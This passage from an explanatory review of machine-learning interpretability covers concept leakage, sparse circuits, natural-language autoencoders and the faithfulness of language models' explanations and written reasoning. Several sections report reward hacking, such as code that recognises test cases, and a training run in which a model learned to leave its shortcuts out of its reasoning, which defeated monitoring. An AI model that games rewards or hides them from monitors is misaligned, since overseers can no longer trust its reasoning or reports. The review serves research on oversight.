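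The extra information comes from the size of the scores. One image might get 0.002 for "is a 4" and another 0.0001. Both scores mean "no", but the difference depends on what the images look like. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the scores for "is a 4" were strongly correlated with the main direction in which the images differ, and position along that direction alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy. Researchers call this "concept leakage". It resembles a selector encoding an answer in its choice of words, but here the code is in the exact scores. Since g had finished training before anyone introduced the odd-or-even task, the two parts can't have developed the code together.

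Joint training can make leakage much worse. In another experiment, the label was positive if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only the first two. If exactly one of those is positive, the third number determines the label. A predictor given only the true values of the two concepts could score at most 0.875 at ranking positive examples above negative ones, where 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.999, so its two concept scores must have carried information about the third number.

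Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes/no concepts can reveal a lot about an image, so rounding every score to 0 or 1 may not solve the problem.

### Where a bird model's accuracy comes from

Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a bird species the same concept labels, based on what most photographs of that species showed. A network that recognizes the species can therefore get every label right without using the beak or the wings, even if the scores are rounded.

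In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the attributes that a person had marked in each photograph. The best classifier identified species with 37.5% accuracy, while concept models typically reach more than 70%. Only one person labeled each photograph, so the marks are noisy and 37.5% isn't a strict limit. But the gap is large enough to suggest that much of the concept models' accuracy doesn't come from the named attributes.

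To find the source, they restricted how much of the photograph each concept score could depend on:

| What each score can depend on | Attributes correct (%) | Species correct, from the scores alone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the photograph | 95.8 | 72.1 |
| A patch of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4 | 42.8 |
| A patch of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0 | 32.0 |
| A patch of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2 | 15.9 |

With 33-pixel patches, the model still got about 90% of the attributes right, but the scores revealed far less about the species. Much of what the scores had contained must have come from other parts of the picture. (Changing the patch size also meant changing the network, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean.)

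Even the scores from small patches often depended on the wrong part of the bird. The patch behind the score was close to the part named in the concept for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts, because the model used the head as evidence for the body, wings and tail. When the researchers trained the model on labels for individual photographs, the figures were 59% and 46%.

They also tested a popular variant, the concept embedding model, which passes a longer list of numbers to f along with each score. Blurring the body part that a concept refers to lowered the concept's score by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. A user who watched only the concept scores would miss most of what had changed.

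Leakage also undermines the user's ability to correct the model. If the "curved beak" score is really a sign of the species, f learns to use it as one. A user who looks at the beak and corrects the score is then changing a number that f uses as evidence of the species rather than as a measure of beak shape.

Some researchers think leakage can be acceptable. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form of it as a concept score containing more information about the label than the true concept does. According to Saralajew and colleagues, the paper defends leakage that stays in a known place, because an accurate model may need some when its list of concepts is incomplete. Saralajew and colleagues agree, but want researchers to find out where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts. This seems reasonable, since a model with leaky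 scores can be useful even though "it has a curved beak" is not its reason for the prediction.

Some designs may also avoid leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for it by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining the model. Any accuracy above chance must then come from something other than the concepts. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage, while an earlier design that works without human concept labels leaked strongly.

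### Circuits in networks with few connections

Researchers name modules and concepts before training. They can also train a network without naming any parts, then look for circuits, which are small sets of connected units that together carry out one behavior. Circuits are hard to isolate in an ordinary network because almost every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, and a single unit may respond to many unrelated things.

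In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to avoid this problem by removing most of a model's connections. They trained small language models on Python code, and after every training step they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually kept fewer, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each unit then has only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many units.

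The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible continuations, such as closing text with a single or a double quotation mark. To find the circuit for a task, they trained a mask over the model's units. Units outside the mask were fixed at their average value, and the training loss combined errors on the task with the number of units kept. This loss is much like the one for choosing a short highlight, except that the mask selects internal units instead of words.

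For the same performance on a task, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar overall ability. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and nine connections:

1. At the opening quotation mark, an early layer produces two signals. One is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second, which determines the closing mark.

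Gao and colleagues found that the model still did the task when they froze everything outside a circuit, but did it very badly when they froze only the circuit. These tests correspond to sufficiency and comprehensiveness respectively, and they share the weakness that a partly frozen network may be in a state that never occurs naturally. The researchers think this would usually make a circuit look worse. They also say their circuits don't fully pass a stricter test, which requires that an irrelevant unit can take any value it has on real text without affecting the result.

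Another of their circuits provides better evidence because it led to a new prediction. This circuit determines whether a list in the code should end with one closing bracket or two. One part responds to opening brackets, the next averages this response over all the text so far, and a third checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model closes both. In 40 tokens, the same two brackets give only 0.05, which implies that the model will mistakenly close only one. When the researchers tested long lists, the complete model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

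However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models with the same ability. With the number of units fixed, removing more connections makes circuits smaller but the model less capable. Larger models with the same number of connections have smaller circuits and are more capable, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models. They also chose the three circuits they studied closely because these looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

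*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a follow-up study, looked at single connections instead of whole circuits. It tested one of OpenAI's sparse models along with other sparse and ordinary models, and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

### Circuits in ordinary networks

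Researchers also look for circuits in ordinary models, since those are the ones most people use. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* describes a well-known experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their analysis suggested that a feature for "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin". (A feature here is a pattern of internal activity that appears to stand for one thing.) When the researchers suppressed this feature and activated one for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento".

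This explanation is post-hoc. To find the features, the researchers trained a substitute network to imitate the original with more readable parts, and the substitute might work differently inside. But they made the change in the original model. The answer probably would not have changed to "Sacramento" if the "Texas" feature had played no part in the original model's computation. So a post-hoc method can find a real part of the computation, provided someone tests the result on the model itself.

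The circuits in sparse models are also post-hoc, because researchers search for the mask after training. Sparse training only makes that search more likely to find a small circuit. In ordinary models, the circuits are often too large to read. Gao and colleagues cite earlier work whose circuits had thousands of units and hundreds of thousands of connections.

They also tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the two together, with simple translators between their internal states at every layer. In the sparse model, they changed the signal for a double quotation mark to the signal for a single one and translated the change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model then became much more likely to output a single mark. They call these results preliminary.

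### Do networks contain explanations?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, offer a general reason to expect such searches to succeed. They claim that a trained network already contains an explanation of its behavior, which researchers can extract. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The world has regularities, so a short description can summarize many observations. An equation and a starting point, for example, are enough to reproduce every position of an ideal pendulum.
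2. Training data come from the world and share these regularities.
3. A network that does well on new data must have captured some of them in its internal structure.
4. This structure produces the network's outputs, so an ideal account of the steps from input to output would explain them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this account the "ur-explanation".
5. An explanation that someone proposes can therefore be right or wrong. It is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's own, layer by layer.

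The fifth step requires more than the same outputs. Suppose one program adds the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, and another computes 100 × 101 ÷ 2. Both output 5,050, but a description of the second is a false explanation of the first.

The third step doesn't apply to everything a network does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that networks sometimes memorize answers or rely on collections of unreliable shortcuts. The computation that produces a memorized answer is just as real, but it may have no short description. Gao and colleagues raise the similar possibility that capable language models do complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture.

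A more serious difficulty is that matching the network's steps isn't enough to explain anything. A complete printout of every number in the network would match perfectly, but nobody would learn much from it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that an explanation must also compress the facts in a way that helps people understand them. How much to compress and what to leave out depend on the reader, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that the best explanation varies with what people already know and what they want to do with it. People therefore have to construct an explanation of the process the network contains, and it is misleading to say that the network contains the explanation itself.

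People might also be unable to understand the result. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss "alien concepts", which a network relies on but no human could grasp. They hope that few important concepts are like this, a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They offer no arguments for it in the paper and say that research in their field can't succeed if it is false.

Explaining a model by its internal parts is still useful despite these objections. If a network goes through definite steps, a claim about those steps can be false even if it predicts every output correctly. The quotation-mark circuit shows that some networks have steps people can follow, although OpenAI had to train the model in an unusual way to make the circuit so small.

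### Putting internal states into words

Natural language autoencoders are an attempt to extract explanations directly as text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced them in 2026. One copy of a language model, the verbalizer, receives the list of numbers that makes up the original model's internal state at one layer, and describes it in a few short English fragments. A second copy, the reconstructor, reads the description and tries to reproduce the numbers. Both train to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. The usual score is

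1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error of always guessing the average state)

If the reconstruction error is 30 and guessing the average gives an error of 100, the score is 0.7. Three Claude models scored between about 0.6 and 0.8.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld argue that this score doesn't show that a description is a good explanation. They imagine a description that first links the state to apologetic words, such as "sorry", and then explains it as the model's decision to put bad news gently. The first half may be enough for the reconstructor to identify the state. The second half explains what the state does, but the score doesn't depend on whether that explanation is true. Replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstructor's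 numerical output.

Some evidence supports this view. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed single claims from the descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims did more harm than removing false ones, which seems to favor the method. But removing a false claim related to the topic also did more harm than removing an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld conclude that claims score well for being close to the right subject. The pattern was noisy, however, and the test covered only claims about the model's input text, not claims about what the model was doing with it.

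Their argument is about the score, and doesn't imply that the descriptions are usually wrong. Anthropic's researchers treat the descriptions as hypotheses and check them by other means. In one case, Claude was writing a rhyming couplet and, according to the description, planned to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, had the reconstructor turn both versions into numbers, and added the difference to the model's internal state. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. This supports the description much better than a high reconstruction score would.

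Such a test can still fail to show what a state means. In another case, researchers changed "even numbers are rewarded" to "even numbers are penalized", and they took the change in the model's choices as evidence of what it believed. Šekrst and Geld point out that the state could equally be a record of the instructions or a tendency toward certain outputs, since the edit would affect the choices in each case.

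The descriptions are hardest to check where people most want to use the method, such as when they want to find out whether a model has a hidden goal. Researchers can plant a goal in a test model and see whether the descriptions reveal it, but for a model in normal use they have no independent record of its goals to compare with the descriptions.

### What makes a part an explanation

A part of a model can explain a prediction only if the model uses it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, drawing on work by the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, say that a pattern of activity represents something only if the pattern contains information about it, removing that information makes the model worse at its task, and inserting the information where it doesn't belong causes a predictable mistake. The "Texas" feature did well on the last test, since replacing it with "California" produced the expected wrong answer.

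The label given to a part also has to be right. The "find" modules and the "curved beak" scores were part of the computation, but often did something other than what their names described. Neither accuracy on the final task nor accuracy on the concepts revealed this. A label deserves more trust if it predicts what the model will do in a new situation, as the account of the bracket circuit did for long lists.

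Finally, the account can't omit anything that matters to the question. Every readable account leaves something out, so whether an omission matters depends on what someone wants to know. In OpenAI's account of the quotation-mark circuit, the signal that determines what the attention head looks for is always the same. The researchers tested this simplification by fixing the signal at one value for all kinds of Python code. The model's errors increased, but only by about 18% as much as when they removed the signal completely. The simplification is harmless for someone asking how the model closes a quotation, but not for someone who needs a guarantee about everything that attention head does.

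## Language models that quote or write out their own reasons

A user can give a chatbot a beer review and ask for a star rating and the words the rating is based on. The chatbot might answer "five stars" and quote "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". The quotation is an extractive rationale, but it lacks the guarantee of a select-then-predict model because the rating could depend on any part of the review.

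Asking a model to quote a review before rating it doesn't guarantee that the rating depends only on the quotation, because the full review is still in the model's input. To guarantee that, a program would have to give the quotation alone to a fresh copy of the model and use that copy's rating. Most people who ask for a quotation want to know the reasons for an answer based on the full review, so researchers have to test whether the quoted words mattered. Sometimes they don't, as when Llama 3 left out the sentence that reversed the adjectives in Puli and colleagues' test.

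### Comparing quotations with highlights and attribution scores

Fayyaz and colleagues tested five models, now several generations old: Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. The models judged whether one sentence contradicts another, checked claims against evidence, and identified medical occupations from biographies. In one version of the prompt, the researchers asked the models for exactly as many words as people had highlighted.

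In one sentence pair, the first sentence mentions five children playing soccer and the second mentions ten children playing. People highlighted "five" and "ten". GPT-4 Turbo quoted "children" and "ten", while Llama-3-8B quoted "children" and "playing", which don't show any contradiction. GPT-4 Turbo agreed most with people overall, with an F1 of 52.5 out of 100 on the sentence pairs, compared with 26.5 for randomly chosen words. On the claims, the other four models scored about the same as randomly chosen words or lower.

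To test faithfulness, Fayyaz and colleagues masked the quoted words, asked for the label again and counted how often it changed. At first, this test was useless for some models. Mistral and Llama 2 were so bad at the sentence pairs that masking every word changed none of their labels. The researchers therefore trained the three open models on each task and repeated the test. These are the percentages of labels that changed on the sentence pairs:

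| Words masked | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted by the model | 16.3 | 33.0 | 22.3 |
| Chosen at random | 27.0 | 26.7 | 28.3 |
| Highest gradient scores | 50.0 | 46.7 | 45.0 |
| Highlighted by people | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.0 |
| All words | 68.7 | 57.3 | 81.3 |

For two of the three models, masking the quoted words changed fewer labels than masking random ones. This may be partly because the models sometimes quoted too few words, or words that weren't in the text, so the researchers masked fewer words than in the random test. The training may also have made the models worse at quoting. Llama-3-8B's agreement with people fell from 43.1 to 30.0 after training, although its labels became much more accurate. On the biographies, masking quoted words changed more labels than masking random ones for all three models, but no more than the best gradient method did.

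Brandl and Eberle (2024) reached a more favorable conclusion in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*. In the revised version, they test Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Mistral models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on labeling movie reviews in three languages, finding signs of forced labor in news articles, and checking claims about climate change.

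Agreement with people depended heavily on the task. Brandl and Eberle measured it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 on the English movie reviews and between 0.12 and 0.24 on the climate claims, where people's agreement with one another also averaged only 0.36.

For the reviews and news articles, the researchers masked words step by step and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell compared with that of the wrong answer. Masking the quoted words caused the steepest fall, ahead of masking words by gradient-based scores. The comparison was uneven, however, because a quotation doesn't rank its words. Brandl and Eberle tested the quoted words and masked the most damaging ones first, while the attribution methods had to use their own rankings. When the researchers masked the quoted words in random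 order, the effect was weaker. The quotations therefore contained words that mattered to the answer, but the models hadn't identified which mattered most.

The attribution methods also gave high scores to tokens that no reader would cite as evidence, such as the name of a news agency or the start marker, a common attention sink. A quotation usually leaves these tokens out, which makes it easier to read but a less complete account of what affected the output.

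### Predicting a model's next answer from its explanation

Most explanations that people get from chatbots are free text, which can't simply be masked. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, instead tested whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. They used 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The test has four steps:

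1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a similar case from the same dataset that differs in at most two features, such as the patient's age.
3. Another language model, the observer, predicts how the first model will answer the new question, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the new question, which shows whether the predictions were right.

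The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer is right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the gain is 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or about 33%. An explanation that makes the observer's predictions worse has a negative gain.

Averaged over five observers, gains for the 18 models ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. In absolute terms, accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The average gain was 42.8% on diabetes cases but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas. Results were similar when the observers read the models' written reasoning instead of the explanations meant for users.

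Some explanations misled observers. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five observers make the wrong prediction after reading it. This happened in 15.1% of cases for the smallest Qwen 3 model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to either drive straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It drove on and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal, but it swerved when the men and women were swapped.

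Across the income task, misleading explanations were more common when the new case had a different education level or occupation. Changes in sex, race or age made almost no difference, so the overall pattern does not match the hidden gender preference that the previous example suggests. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly had trouble describing how they weighed the relevant facts.

A positive gain doesn't show that an explanation came from knowledge of the model's own workings. A sensible reason for an answer might help an observer no matter who wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer:

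| Model family | Gain with its own explanations (%) | Gain with another family's explanations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 |

A model's own explanations were better than outsiders' in every family, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. Some models could have drawn on reasoning they had written earlier, but the Gemma models had written none and still had a small advantage. However, outsiders' explanations achieved between 88% and 95% of the gain, so most of the benefit seems to come from a reasonable account of why a model might give that answer, and only a small part from information available to the model alone.

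The results also may not apply to a model that has a reason to mislead, because Mayne and colleagues tested yes/no decisions in which the models had no clear incentive to misreport. They caution that an average gain is little assurance when a single failure could be dangerous.

### Whether the usual tests suit language models

*From Plausible to Actionable* argues that the standard ways of measuring faithfulness don't work for explanations of this kind. Its main target is tests that delete or change words and watch the answer, and it makes three objections:

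- A language model can give different answers to the same question, so a changed answer after an edit may be chance.
- Small changes in spacing or punctuation can also change an answer, so the edit may have had an effect unrelated to the meaning of the deleted words.
- A model may answer from background knowledge, or react to the strangeness of the edited text, for example by refusing to answer.

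These are good reasons not to rely on a single masked text, but they don't rule out better tests. Repeating the question many times shows how much of the change is due to chance. Mayne and colleagues did this with two models and calculated the best possible gain for an observer who knew each model's most common answer to every question. It was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma-3-27B, while the actual gains were about 35%, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall. Their test also uses real cases, which avoids much of the strangeness of texts with gaps.

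The third objection partly supports masking tests. *From Plausible to Actionable* acknowledges that if a model gives the same answer without the words it cited as its reasons, that can be evidence that the explanation is unfaithful. This evidence isn't conclusive, since the remaining text might support the same answer.

The paper's more basic argument is that a language model has no access to the process that produces its answers, so it writes an explanation the same way it writes any other text. The small advantage of self-explanations in Mayne and colleagues' experiment counts against the strongest version of this claim, but it's compatible with a weaker version, that most of an explanation is a plausible reconstruction.

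*From Plausible to Actionable* proposes judging explanations by whether they help people act well. For example, a medical model could present the evidence for and against several diagnoses and let the doctor decide. The doctor can check that evidence without knowing whether it influenced the model. This works when the user needs an argument about the patient, but not when an auditor needs to know why a model rejected a loan application. The paper also says that people can't safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

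### Training a model to name what changed its answer

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) tried to improve explanations by rewarding models for accurate ones. In one of their examples, a model is asked why Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and it answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. If the text says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the model might answer that Jordan wanted to take the credit. The explanation should mention "secretly" if the word changes the answer and leave it out if it doesn't.

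The score is the correlation between whether the insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions the insertion. Suppose the insertion changed the answer in 50 of 100 cases. If the explanation mentions it in 40 of those and in 10 of the other 50, the score is 0.6. Always or never mentioning the insertion would score 0.

Cheah and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B in two ways. The simpler method taught them to say yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their answer. On new examples, Llama's score rose from −0.01 to 0.54 and Qwen's from 0.11 to 0.55. But these models still didn't mention the word when they explained their answers, and often wrote that it had no effect.

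The other method, reinforcement learning, rewarded the model whenever its explanation mentioned an influential word or omitted an irrelevant one. Explanation scores rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen, and both models also improved on datasets they hadn't trained on. The researchers ran the same experiments with hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A" and reported scores of 0.664 and 0.607. However, the paper gives the same two figures for the yes/no training, so the results for inserted words are safer to rely on.

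Before training, Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions changed the models' answers, and they didn't update these records as the models changed. They point out that the scores might have risen partly because the models' answers drifted toward the old records. The models may also have learned which kinds of words tend to change an answer, without any insight into their own processing. Llama did show some transfer to hints, scoring 0.18 after training only on inserted words, but Qwen didn't.

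The reward also depends only on whether one inserted word appears in the explanation, so everything else in the text could be false. Training made the explanations shorter, especially when the models left the word out. Shorter explanations are less likely to mention the word wrongly, but they tell the reader less.

### Reasoning that comes before the answer

Language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each word they write becomes input for the next, so the reasoning can be a step in computing the answer. But a language model still has the original question, unlike the second network in Camburu and colleagues' ExplainThenPredict, which receives only the explanation. The written reasoning is a step in the computation only to the extent that the answer depends on it.

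Researchers can test this by changing the reasoning and letting the model continue. Suppose the question is how much 12 bottles cost at $3 each with a discount of $6, and the model writes "12 × 3 = 36, and 36 − 6 = 30". There are two simple tests:

- **Cutting:** Remove the reasoning, or everything after the first step, and ask for the answer immediately. If the model still answers 30, it didn't need the missing text.
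- **Altering:** Change 36 to 46 and let the model continue from there. If it answers 40, the answer depends on the written number.

Cheah and colleagues credit Lanham and colleagues (2023) with tests of this type, which remove parts of the reasoning or insert mistakes.

Removing a model's written reasoning, or altering a step in it, is not a conclusive test when the answer stays the same. A model that can find the answer without the text may still have used it when it was there. If a step was altered, the model may not have used the text, or it may have used it and corrected the mistake. A changed answer is clearer evidence that the text matters, though part of the effect may come from how unusual the altered text is.

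Even if the answer depends on the reasoning, the reasoning can leave out something important. Other tests therefore add a hint to the question, such as a suggested answer, and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) cites work by Turpin and colleagues in which models often relied on such hints without mentioning them, and later work that found the same in models trained to reason. Mayne and colleagues object that these tests become less informative as models improve, because better models follow misleading hints less often. They quote Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company acknowledges that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

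Tapwal and colleagues tried to make quoted evidence a necessary step for language models that judge summaries. Normally, such a judge picks the better summary and then justifies the choice, and labels showing who supposedly wrote each summary can affect both. In their method, the judge first writes notes on accuracy, completeness and other criteria, with quoted passages. It can't edit these notes, and it must score the summaries from them alone before ranking them. Tapwal and colleagues report that irrelevant labels had much less influence on the rankings and explanations with this method.

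As in a select-then-predict design, the choice of passages could still depend on anything in the input, including the labels. If the summaries also remain in the model's input during scoring, only an instruction limits the model to the notes.

### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Developers can also damage written reasoning by training on it. In reinforcement learning, models sometimes find shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly, which is called reward hacking. For example, a model may write code that recognizes the test cases and prints the expected results. The model may discuss the shortcut openly in its reasoning, which makes it easy to detect.

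*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of it in the model's solutions became 26% more common. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. If the signs are a good measure of the shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were about 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned.

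In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the training process, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty probably caused the change. Google analyzed a small run that wasn't part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere, but the company cites the result as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

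The result resembles Pruthi and colleagues' experiment with attention, in which penalizing attention to pronouns hid the model's use of them but didn't stop it. In both cases, the model could lower the penalty by changing the evidence of its behavior instead of the behavior itself. Cheah and colleagues also train on what a model writes, but they reward the model for mentioning a word only if that word changed its answer. This encourages disclosure, but only of influences that researchers already know how to test.

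*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, found that leading models can increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. When they do, a monitor has no written steps to check and would have to rely on the model's actions or on methods that read its internal states.

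## Arguments for built-in and for post-hoc explanations

The choice between built-in and post-hoc explanations matters most when a prediction can affect a prison sentence or a patient's treatment. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for using only models with built-in explanations in such situations.

Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. An explanation, in Rudin's sense, is a second model that is supposed to reproduce most of what the black box does. The argument runs roughly as follows:

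1. If an explanation always matched the black box, it would be the same model, and nobody would need the black box.
2. A separate explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs.
3. When a decision has serious consequences, people can't trust explanations that are sometimes wrong, and so they can't trust the black box either.
4. A model that people can understand directly, with about the same accuracy, usually exists.
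5. People should therefore use that model instead of explaining a black box.

### Whether an explanation has to be wrong

Rudin writes that "Explanations must be wrong," but the reasoning shows only that a separate explanation must be incomplete or sometimes wrong. A second model meant to stand in for the first on every input must be wrong on some of them, but a narrower explanation can be true. For example, deleting "good" from "not good" lowers the classifier's probability of a negative label from 0.9 to 0.6. That statement is true, though it leaves out most of what the classifier does.

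Rudin also objects to incomplete explanations, which can be useless even when they are accurate. In one example, heatmaps show which parts of a photograph affect a network's output for each label. The map for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". Both maps may be accurate, but they don't explain why the network preferred one label to the other.

Rudin also points out that an explanation can match a model's predictions without describing how the model makes them. One example is COMPAS, a secret scoring system that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race was a factor in the simple model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks it is entirely possible that COMPAS uses only factors such as age and criminal history, which are correlated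 with race.

A figure such as "90% agreement with the original model" is therefore hard to interpret. Anyone who can run both models can easily find the 10% of cases in which they disagree and discard the explanation there. The other 90% are more of a problem, because two models can agree for different reasons.

### How much the errors matter

Rudin argues that if a tenth of explanations are wrong and nobody knows which ones, people can't trust any of them. This argument is strong for a defendant, who has only one decision to worry about, but weaker for a developer looking for faults that recur across thousands of predictions. Rudin mentions a network for reading X-rays that relied on the word "portable", which indicated the type of X-ray machine. Rudin thinks even a black box with post-hoc explanations would have revealed this fault.

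A black box may also be trustworthy even if its explanations are not, since a model can have a long record of accurate predictions that nobody can explain. But the defendant can't tell from that record whether the model made a mistake in this case.

Simple models do reduce another kind of error, typing mistakes in the input data. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If each has a 1% chance of containing a typing error, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. For a model with three inputs, it is about 3%. This argument supports small models but not built-in explanations in general, because a select-then-predict model consists of two neural networks and may process as much input as an ordinary classifier.

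### Whether an equally accurate model exists

Rudin's main example of an alternative to COMPAS fits in a few lines. It predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

- if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest;
- otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offenses, predict an arrest;
- otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offenses, predict an arrest;
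- otherwise, predict no arrest.

A program called CORELS found these rules by minimizing

share of wrong predictions + λ · (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it reduces the share of wrong predictions by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, the three rules' rates of correct and false alarms were similar to those of COMPAS. A judge can apply the rules by hand and see that they don't use the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS doesn't use it either, but Rudin suspects many judges don't know this.

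Rudin gives other examples from similar data. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. In a 2018 competition on credit scoring, models that people could read did as well as black boxes with explanations. Rudin makes the claim about equal accuracy most strongly for this type of data, where each input has a clear meaning, such as a person's age or number of offenses, but also argues that some interpretable models can match black boxes on images.

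Rudin also makes a more general argument about all the models that do nearly as well as the best one on a given dataset. If this group is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. Rudin presents this as a theory that would explain the examples, not as a proof. It is less convincing for text and images, where the inputs are words and pixels, because a short list of rules about single pixels is unlikely to recognize a sparrow.

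For images, Rudin therefore uses a different kind of model. A network for identifying birds stores parts of training photographs as prototypes, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. It measures how similar parts of a new photograph are to each prototype and predicts the species from a weighted sum of the similarities. So far, such networks have been about as accurate as the ones they were built from. Their explanations are part of the computation but much less transparent than the three rules. The network learns how to measure similarity, so a user can see that it matched two heads but not what made them similar.

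The evidence for text is mixed. Jacovi and Goldberg collected results for select-then-predict models on nine datasets and compared their errors with those of similar networks trained on full texts. Errors were 7% to 160% higher with the design of Lei and colleagues, 0% to 199% higher with that of Bastings and colleagues, and 0% to 90% higher with FRESH. These percentages are large partly because the full-text networks had low errors. For example, an increase of 160% can mean that a score fell from 0.95 to 0.87, because the distance from a perfect score grew from 0.05 to 0.13. *Learn from A Rationalist* later found almost no loss on movie reviews, so a loss isn't inevitable, but nobody can assume that a select-then-predict model will be as accurate as one that reads the full text. Jacovi and Goldberg add that people can highlight their reasons without getting worse at the task, so readers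 may not expect a model to lose accuracy when it does the same.

Rudin's policy proposals allow for such differences. The stricter one would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions, but only when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The milder one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The milder proposal makes sense even if Rudin is too optimistic about text and images, because it would show the difference in accuracy between the black box and the interpretable methods in each case.

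### The case for explaining a finished model

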